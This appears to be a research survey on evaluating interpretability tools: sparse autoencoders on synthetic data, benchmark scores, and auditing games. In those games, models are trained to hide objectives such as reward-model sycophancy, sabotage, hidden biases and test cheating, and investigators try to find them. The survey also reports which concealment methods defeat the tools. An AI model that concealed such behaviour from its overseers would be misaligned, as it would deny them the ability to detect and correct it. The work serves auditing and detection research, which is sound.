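The first line, the encoder, computes the strengths *z*, with ReLU replacing negative numbers by zero. Each entry of *z* is called a latent. The second line, the decoder, adds up the latents' directions, which are the columns of *W*<sub>dec</sub>, to reconstruct the activations. Training minimises

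loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · Σ |*z<sub>j</sub>*|,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises active latents. A larger λ means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Some designs drop the penalty. TopK, for instance, keeps the *K* largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations from a few latents. Users hope that it will also find the true directions that make up the activations, but the loss does not measure this, and they cannot check it on a real model, where the true directions are unknown. Artificial activations are the natural first test because researchers can build them to fit the hypothesis that activations are sums of a few directions. They choose the directions, add up a few at a time, train an autoencoder on the sums and compare the directions it learned with the ones they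 chose.

### A test with 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at once. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once. These settings matched the data more closely than anyone could manage with a real model.

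When all features were equally common, three of the four designs reconstructed about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction (identical directions have a similarity of 1). The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK applies this limit only on average across a batch.

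In the more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs reconstructed 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct much of the variance while missing nearly all the rare ones. The failures with equally common features need another explanation. In those cases, the autoencoders must have found other sets of directions whose combinations approximate the same activations.

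### Partly random autoencoders on real models

On real models, researchers rely on scores that can be computed without a known answer. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these scores distinguish a fully trained autoencoder from baselines with parts kept at or near random values. In one baseline, the decoder's directions stay random and only the encoder learns. In another, the encoder stays random except for the thresholds at which latents become active. In a third, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

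The table shows results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, where guessing would score 0.5. Fact editing measures whether changing latents can make the model output that Paris is in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris, such as which language is spoken there.

| Score | Fully trained | Directions nearly fixed | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
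|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Concept detection | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Fact editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A fourth score, automatic interpretability, uses one language model to describe a latent and another to predict, from that description, which texts activate it. The trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the one with nearly fixed directions 0.88.

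In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues compare the trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) with whichever baseline did best on each score. Across two models and three layers, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for fact editing. Their claim that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" is therefore too strong.

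The "nearly fixed" directions can also learn a lot. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The completely fixed baselines are therefore better evidence, and they still detect concepts surprisingly well, so a high score means little without a partly random autoencoder's score for comparison.

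On real models, partly random versions of TopK again scored close to the trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage on artificial data does not carry over. But if the scores barely distinguish learned directions from random ones, they also cannot show whether TopK found more of the real model's features.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) randomizes the language model instead of the autoencoder. In many settings, autoencoders trained on activations from language models with random weights got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models, although a random model has learned no concepts.

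### Hierarchy, correlation and overlap

The features in the 3,200-feature test were independent, which real features are unlikely to be. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger artificial dataset, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most of the features belong to hierarchies, like one in which "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and never together with another breed. Some features tend to occur together, and the features' directions overlap because there are far more features than dimensions.

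The autoencoders had only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because the same is thought to be true of autoencoders trained on real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent to the closest true feature and measured how well the latent's activity indicated that feature. The best design was Matryoshka, which trains the first few latents to reconstruct the activations without the rest, encouraging them to represent general concepts. It reached an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations with the correct labels.

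Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, reconstructed activations best but recovered features poorly. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, its reconstruction improved and its recovery got worse, apparently because it was using accidental overlaps to fit the activations. Researchers could not have seen this on a real model, where they can't adjust overlap or measure recovery.

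The ranking of designs is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same benchmark, and Matryoshka came last. They used their own training settings and a different measure of recovery, so a design's rank can depend on these choices even when the artificial data are the same.

### What failure and success on artificial activations imply

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a "lower-bound test". It builds activations by summing feature directions, so they argue that an autoencoder design that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to work on a real model.

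Failure on artificial data is informative, as it was with hand-built networks. If a design fails even where the hypothesis holds, a false hypothesis can't explain every disappointing result. The design might still do better on a real model, because the artificial data could be harder in some other way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or the right amount of correlation, hierarchy and overlap. They estimate that their overlap is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If the real number is much smaller, the benchmark may be too hard. However, the main pattern stayed the same when they varied the correlation, the depth of the hierarchy and other properties.

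Success on artificial activations proves much less. When Korznikov and colleagues changed only how common the features were, TopK went from recovering nearly every feature to 43% of them. Real activations may differ from artificial ones in many more ways. Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include in the artificial data.

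They do find that the benchmark reproduces several patterns from real models, such as Matryoshka autoencoders finding good features despite reconstructing activations poorly, and take this as evidence that its results transfer. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because they knew the patterns in advance. The evidence that Matryoshka autoencoders find better features in real models also comes from scores that may be unreliable.

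### Checking the scores against true quality

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined six scores from SAEBench, the standard benchmark collection. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the artificial data from SynthSAEBench, computed how closely their directions matched the true ones, and checked whether the scores ranked the autoencoders in the same order as this measure did.

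He could do this for three kinds of score. Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents to detect a concept. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents tied to one class, say nurses, and checks whether this damages a classifier for nurses but not those for other professions. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all doctors are men, then deletes the latents for gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

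The table gives the rank correlation with true quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and a negative number means better autoencoders tend to score worse. The three columns show results for using 1, 4 and 16 latents in sparse probing, and for deleting 10, 100 and 500 latents in the other two metrics.

| Score | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
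| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP on features too rare for the autoencoder to learn | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing passed, but it hardly distinguishes good autoencoders from better ones. Probes using 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy in nearly all the autoencoders, even though the autoencoders' similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

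At its usual setting of 10 latents, TPP was unrelated to true quality, and it correlated better on the rare features, where it should not have correlated at all. At the same setting, SCR ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, though its correlation with true quality looks acceptable. That correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the artificial data. Both scores also fell during training on a real model when 500 latents were deleted, as if training made an autoencoder worse. Chanin recommends against using either score.

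Automatic interpretability and RAVEL, the fact-editing test, could not be checked in this way because the first needs real text and the second a real language model, and the artificial data contain neither. Chanin could only measure their consistency. Both gave nearly the same overall result when he repeated them on one autoencoder, but a consistent score can still measure the wrong thing. These are also the two scores on which Korznikov and colleagues' nearly fixed autoencoder did about as well as the trained one.

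Chanin acknowledges that even a score that passes may be misleading on real models. Sparse probing can also rank autoencoders correctly without showing that the best one has found most of the features.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

A practical task avoids some of these problems, because people can tell whether a tool helps without knowing the true features. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders help to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. The alternative was a linear probe, which computes

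score = *w* · *x* + *b*

from the activations *x*, with weights *w* and a constant *b* learned from labelled examples. The autoencoder version was the same kind of classifier, but it used only a few latents. Smith and colleagues expected this to make it more reliable on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier with access to every activation has more opportunities to pick up accidental patterns.

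The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 from other sources. The test set included new jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to comply with harmful requests. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single latent could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than those trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

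The autoencoder did help expose a flaw in the training data. One of the best latents for separating the two classes responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the autoencoder too.

This result and similar ones elsewhere led the team to give autoencoder research a lower priority, though they kept autoencoders as one of their tools. Sam Marks, who co-developed the method on which TPP and SCR are based, objected that the experiment relies on a separate assumption, that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. If that is false, even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better classifiers. Smith and colleagues partly agree, and say they are now less sure that an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe.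 Their result is therefore good evidence about which tool to use for this task, but weaker evidence about whether autoencoders find a model's true features.

### Scarce, unbalanced, noisy and shifted data

A single task might just be unsuitable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline was on the front page. They made the tasks harder in four ways, in each of which concept-level latents might plausibly help:

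- **Scarce data:** they trained on as few as two examples.
- **Unbalanced data:** one answer made up as little as 5% of the examples.
- **Noisy data:** they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Shifted data:** on eight tasks, the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

Comparing many autoencoder classifiers with one baseline would favour the autoencoders, since one of many may do best by chance. For scarce and unbalanced data, Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated a developer who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They measured whether adding autoencoder classifiers to the available methods improved results on new data, and on average it did not. For noisy and shifted data, where validation results are misleading, they compared one autoencoder classifier directly with logistic regression,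 a standard linear probe, and the probe did better overall.

A latent that appeared to represent mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent was closer to a detector for the English expression than for the concept its English examples had suggested.

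The result also depended on the strength of the baseline. When both methods used only the last token (a word or part of a word) of each text, the autoencoder beat the baseline on 2.2% of tasks. When only the autoencoder could use the whole text, it won on 19.6%. Giving the baseline a good way to use the whole text as well reduced this to 8.7%.

These results agree with SynthSAEBench, where linear probes also beat autoencoders. That comparison was less favourable to autoencoders, though, because each latent had to identify a feature alone, while Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on up to 128 latents.

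### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that such tests use autoencoders for the wrong purpose. Harmful intent is a known concept, so a linear probe can learn to detect it directly from labelled examples, and an autoencoder's reconstruction cannot contain more information about it than the original activations do. Autoencoders can instead help researchers find concepts they have not thought of and so cannot label. For example, an autoencoder can supply a list of headline properties that might attract readers.

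This distinction fits the evidence fairly well, since Smith and colleagues' one positive result was finding a pattern they had not been looking for. But discovery methods should also be compared with simpler baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to find that AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended in a full stop, while human ones often ended in a space. They then found the same flaw by running an ordinary linear probe on other texts and seeing where it responded most strongly. An autoencoder may still have an advantage when a dataset has more than one flaw, because it can separate several patterns, while the probe gives only one direction per task.

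Feature recovery on artificial data matters more for discovery than for classifying known concepts. A developer with labelled examples of a concept can train a linear probe even if the autoencoder has no suitable latent, but an auditor using an autoencoder to look for hidden behaviour in a language model will miss a concept that has no latent. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, most of the features the autoencoders missed were rare.

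## Language models trained to hide a behaviour

Researchers can measure how often an audit misses a hidden behaviour by hiding one in a model themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a language model to behave in a certain way without admitting it. Investigators who don't know the behaviour then try to find it with a given set of tools. The trained behaviour is the known answer, and the score is the share of attempts in which the investigators find it.

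### From human teams to AI investigators

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had four teams of researchers look for a language model's hidden objective. The model had learned to aim for high scores from the reward model, a program that rates a language model's answers during training, and to hide this objective. Three of the four teams discovered it.

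Four teams are too few to show which tools help, and people can't replay the game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can start afresh any number of times. It solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Tools for interpreting activations and for searching the training data were key to winning. However, Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on a new one.

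Some researchers include harmless models in their games, because an investigator who suspected every model would otherwise never raise a false alarm. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. The auditor classified all five correctly with the help of an AI agent, but the agent alone detected only one saboteur. This game was easier than most because the saboteurs had not been taught to hide. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five misbehaving models with a control trained on the same prompts but with well-behaved answers.

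### How the auditing tools work

Some tools only change how the investigator prompts the model. With prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "The secret is", and the model continues it. Another tool makes the model write the user's next message, because a model trained not to reveal a secret in its own answers may still reveal it when writing as the user.

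Other tools use the model's activations. Besides sparse autoencoders, there are three main kinds.

The logit lens produces a list of words associated with the activations at an earlier layer of a language model. It takes the step that normally converts the final layer's activations into a probability for each possible next token and applies it to the earlier layer. A newer version, the Jacobian lens, first corrects for how later layers transform the activations.

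Steering by activation differences requires a copy of the model from before it learned the behaviour. The investigator runs both copies on the same texts and computes

δ = average of (*h*<sub>after</sub> − *h*<sub>before</sub>),

where *h* stands for the activations at a given position in the text. Adding a multiple of δ to the activations while the model writes exaggerates whatever the training changed, so traces of the training material may appear in the output.

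An activation oracle is a second language model that answers questions about activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. It learned to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, to classify texts from their activations, and to predict the words before or after a passage. The question contains placeholders, and at each one the program changes the oracle's own activations *h* to

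*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖,

where *v* is the activations under study. The scaling makes the added part as large as *h* itself.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the next-best tool that uses activations. On two of three kinds of secret, it also did at least as well as the best method that uses only the model's text. But its answers are often wrong, and because it has not learned to express uncertainty, an auditor cannot tell which ones to trust.

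An oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that rather than from anything hidden, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns. Karvonen and colleagues had checked for this with models that had learned facts about fictional people. The prompt gave only a name, so the oracle could not find the person's favourite food in the text. For the openly available models, the oracle's accuracy was about 14%, against 5% for the same model without oracle training, so it extracted some hidden information, but not much.

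### Traces of narrow training

A tool may succeed in an auditing game only because of how the researchers trained the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each finetuned on a single subject, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking cakes. They computed δ, the average difference in activations between the finetuned model and the original, from the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. When they used δ to steer a cake-baking model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began a text on a "Cake Baking Method".

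An AI agent that saw such outputs identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models, after at most five exchanges with each. It gave a detailed and largely correct description for only 30%. An agent without the outputs identified at least the broad subject for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by representing cakes whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the component of the trained model's activations along δ with the original model's. All three models became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

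Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. One ordinary text for every ten training documents already made a clear difference, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the training. But the mixing also left the false facts less firmly implanted, especially in one of the Llama models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. So a tool that easily detects narrow training may find nothing in a model that picked up an unwanted behaviour during ordinary training.

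### AuditBench

A useful benchmark needs models trained in several ways. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave a large Llama model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They taught each behaviour either with sample conversations or with 40,000 invented documents that described it.

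The models often disclosed their behaviour when asked about it, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them further to hide it. One method trained the models only on answers from which another model had removed the disclosure. The other, KTO, also penalised the original disclosures. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of discouraging disclosure produced 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

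| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the three best tools were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue raw text, it never did.

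How much the tools that read or change activations helped depended on how the models were trained. When the models had learned the behaviour from documents and had seen only good answers in the secrecy training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models taught with conversations, and after KTO they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. On the hardest models, which were taught with conversations and then trained with KTO, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

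A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. Other tools wasted the agent's time. Models steered towards honesty, for example, often reported faults they did not have. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The gap may shrink as agents improve, since the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model. But measuring a tool's accuracy in isolation can't replace measuring how much it helps the investigator.

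### The Model Organism Lottery

AuditBench shows that detection varies with the training method, but some methods may have produced stronger behaviour, which is easier to notice. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this difference in strength. They trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines in any military context.

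Six of the seven training methods add the quirk to a finished chat model. They use sample conversations, documents, or pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. Training on pairs of answers is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The seventh method adds the quirk during the DPO stage of the model's original training, so the model learns it along with everything else. This is closer to how a real model might acquire an unwanted behaviour, but it requires access to the original training data.

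Szablewski and colleagues measured the strength of each quirk as the share of answers to relevant prompts that showed it. They adjusted the amount of training data and the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, until the training methods produced quirks of similar strength. For Italian food, the original OLMo model showed the quirk in 3.0% of answers and the trained versions in 9.2% to 14.5%. The quirks almost never appeared in answers to 1,000 unrelated prompts. Szablewski and colleagues excluded the submarine models trained on documents because ordinary samples of their output revealed the quirk too often.

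The models were not perfectly matched, as the strongest Italian-food model showed its quirk about 1.6 times as often as the weakest, though part of that gap is sampling error. But detection varied far more than this within each quirk. The model with the quirk built into its original training was usually the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. The ranking of the other training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the original model.

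Szablewski and colleagues then produced 96 distilled models, each trained on the answers of a teacher model that already had the quirk. Teacher and student came from different model families, because students can pick up hidden traits from a teacher of the same family. The table gives the average share of cases in which an investigator using an activation oracle found the quirk.

| How the model got its quirk | Quirk found |
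|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Built into the original training | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

One possible reason, they suggest, is that the artificial data used to add a quirk have an unusual style, which affects the activations separately from the quirk itself. A distilled model is trained instead on its teacher's ordinary answers, in which the quirk appears only occasionally. This would fit Minder and colleagues' explanation, since in both cases the tools would be detecting the training material as much as the behaviour.

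The earlier experiment's result on mixing in unrelated data is harder to reconcile with the findings of Szablewski and colleagues. In their eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made quirks harder to find in two cases, made them easier to find in two, and made little difference in four. They kept the strength of the behaviour constant, whereas in the earlier experiment mixing also weakened the false beliefs. Some of the earlier effect may therefore have come from weaker behaviour, although the beliefs weakened only slightly in two of the three models.

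Chance is unlikely to explain the differences between training methods. Szablewski and colleagues repeated the training for the cake quirk with the data in three different orders, and the results hardly changed. But the tools were poor at finding this quirk, so the results had little room to vary. The models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones could behave differently. The best results also required a copy of the model from before the training, which outside auditors of a commercial model often lack.

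### Pando

An investigator may also succeed because the model reveals its behaviour in conversation, without the tool having helped. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) control what the model reveals. They trained 720 small models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden decision rule. Each input has ten named fields, such as colour and horsepower, and the rule uses between one and four of them.

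A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, and another third to give a false explanation that mentions only irrelevant fields. The rest were not trained to give explanations. An AI investigator sees one model's answers to ten inputs, plus the output of one tool, and predicts the model's answers to 90 more inputs. The table shows the investigator's average accuracy.

| Extra information | No explanation training | Honest | Misleading |
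|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

If the model is honest, asking it about the behaviour works best. Otherwise, the only methods that gave a consistent benefit were two feature attribution methods, the gradient and a refinement of it called relevance patching. An AI agent spent about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator and gained only another one to two points.

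Zhong and colleagues also measured what explained the variation in each tool's scores. For relevance patching, whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation, beyond the effects of which field it was and what value it had. For the logit lens, it explained only 2%, while the identity of the field alone explained 47%. The logit lens scores therefore mostly reflected which field an input mentioned, such as colour, rather than whether that field affected the decision.

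The task in Pando suits attribution methods because the hidden rule depends on a few labelled fields and these methods score each field. A tendency to flatter users has no such fields, so Pando's ranking of tools may not apply to that kind of behaviour.

### Criteria for a valid model organism

Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the tools. In *How to train your model organism* (October 2026), Wang and colleagues proposed three checks that compare each model with the original it was made from.

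| Criterion | Measurement | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is present | How often it occurs with its trigger, and without | Often with, rarely without |
| General abilities are intact | Tests of knowledge and chat quality | Same as the original |
| Reasoning looks natural | How often a classifier can tell it from the original's | 50%, which is chance |
| Activations look natural | Share of words read from δ that reveal the training's purpose | 0% |

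The last two rows make up their third criterion, natural output. None of the eleven earlier projects they reviewed had reported all of these measurements. When they tested 80 of the Pando models, chat quality was 86% of the original's and the naturalness score for reasoning was only 47%. Retraining with DPO largely repaired the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most, so its poor result in Pando may be partly due to this damage.

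Wang and colleagues therefore recommend DPO over training on sample answers. They also suggest moving the trained model's weights part of the way back to the original's:

*W* = (1 − *q*) · *W*<sub>original</sub> + *q* · *W*<sub>trained</sub>,

where *q* is between 0 and 1. They tried this on a model trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients. At *q* = 0.8 the bias was as frequent as before, while at 0.6 it was too rare to be useful. Medical accuracy and natural reasoning recovered as *q* fell.

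They advise against mixing in chat data, contrary to Minder and colleagues. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the model's reasoning less natural because the model adopted the style of the added data, such as bullet points. But their medical models' activations contained almost no traces even without mixing, so there was little to remove. It seems best to measure the traces first and add other data only if the traces are strong.

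The criteria measure resemblance to the original model, but a tool's users care about resemblance to models that went wrong without anyone intending it. If those models leave readable traces, requiring natural activations would make the test too hard. Better scores also did not make a bias consistently easier or harder to find. The Jacobian lens revealed more of a racial bias in models with higher medical accuracy, but less of a gender bias in models with better chat quality. Wang and colleagues also warn that researchers could optimise for the scores without making their models more realistic.

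### Is a planted behaviour an easy case?

Researchers know what behaviour a model organism was trained to hide, so they can check whether a tool finds it. Zhong and colleagues defend model organisms by arguing that a tool that fails on a simple planted rule is unlikely to work in a real audit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the same argument for artificial activations.

This argument assumes that planted behaviours are easier to find. They usually are in several respects, because the model has one known behaviour, the training often leaves traces, and the investigator may have the original model for comparison. But the damage that Wang and colleagues found could make a tool perform worse than it would on an undamaged model. Training a model not to confess can also make it less likely to reveal its behaviour than a model that acquired an unwanted behaviour by accident. A tool's failure is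 therefore most convincing when the training has not otherwise damaged the model and the tool fails across several training methods.

The same activation oracles found 41.1% of quirks in directly trained models and 5.6% in some distilled ones, so success on one kind of model is limited evidence that a tool will work on others. Sheshadri and colleagues and Szablewski and colleagues both recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways. That would show how far a result depends on the training method, but all of these models would still have planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the measured uplift transfers to behaviour that arises naturally.

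## Testing tools on behaviour that nobody planted

When a behaviour arises naturally, nobody knows its cause, but researchers can still change the prompt and measure what the model does. For example, if a model misreads code because of a misleading name, the mistake should disappear when someone changes the name. Researchers can therefore judge an explanation by its predictions without knowing the correct one.

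### Explanations as predictions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into a test of counterfactual simulatability for explanations written in ordinary sentences. In one example, they asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to get there too. It said the opposite, so the explanation misled the reader about the model even though it was factually correct.

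For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten related questions, and people decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied. The main score is

precision = questions to which the model gave the implied answer / questions to which the explanation implied an answer.

If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 83%. A second score, generality, is higher when the questions differ more from one another.

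On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4, and had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations. Both models are now obsolete, but the test is still in use. Its main weakness was that it had no baseline, so an observer might have predicted many of the answers without reading the explanation. Later versions also test an observer who sees everything except the explanation, and report the difference between the two observers.

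### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

*Would this change your answer?*, which Karvonen, Ong and colleagues published in August 2026, applies the idea to real conversations. Their program, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.

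The same model then runs roughly 10 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In each one, it edits the prompt and samples another 30 responses, and a second model counts how many show the behaviour. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation, and the researchers discard investigations with low scores.

In one case, a user had asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contained the function

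randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min,

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first term is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained it. The table shows the main experiments.

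| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both names replaced by "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" replaced | 17% |
| Only "min" replaced | 7% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added on what the parameters do | 73% |
| Surrounding code removed | 93% |

The mistake therefore depends mainly on having two names that together suggest a range.

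Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects as known answers, because many of the investigator's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. An edit counts as effective if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changes the rate by at most 15. Replacing both names is effective and removing the surrounding code is ineffective, while the change to "upper" and "lower" falls in between, so the test would leave it out. The wide gap makes it less likely that an ineffective edit is mistaken for an effective one by chance, or the reverse. If a behaviour occurs half the time, its rate in two batches of 30 responses to the same prompt will typically differ by about 10 points.

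The ineffective edits are not obviously irrelevant, since the investigator chose to try each one. For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 labelled edits. The researchers then balanced the two labels and removed cases with a vague mechanism, edits whose effect did not replicate, and edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 edits.

### Three tools and no uplift

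An AI predictor read the conversation and a description of one edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also query a tool up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. In a natural-language autoencoder, as described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, one copy of a model describes an activation in words and a second copy reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

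The table gives each predictor's AUC on the Gemma edits.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

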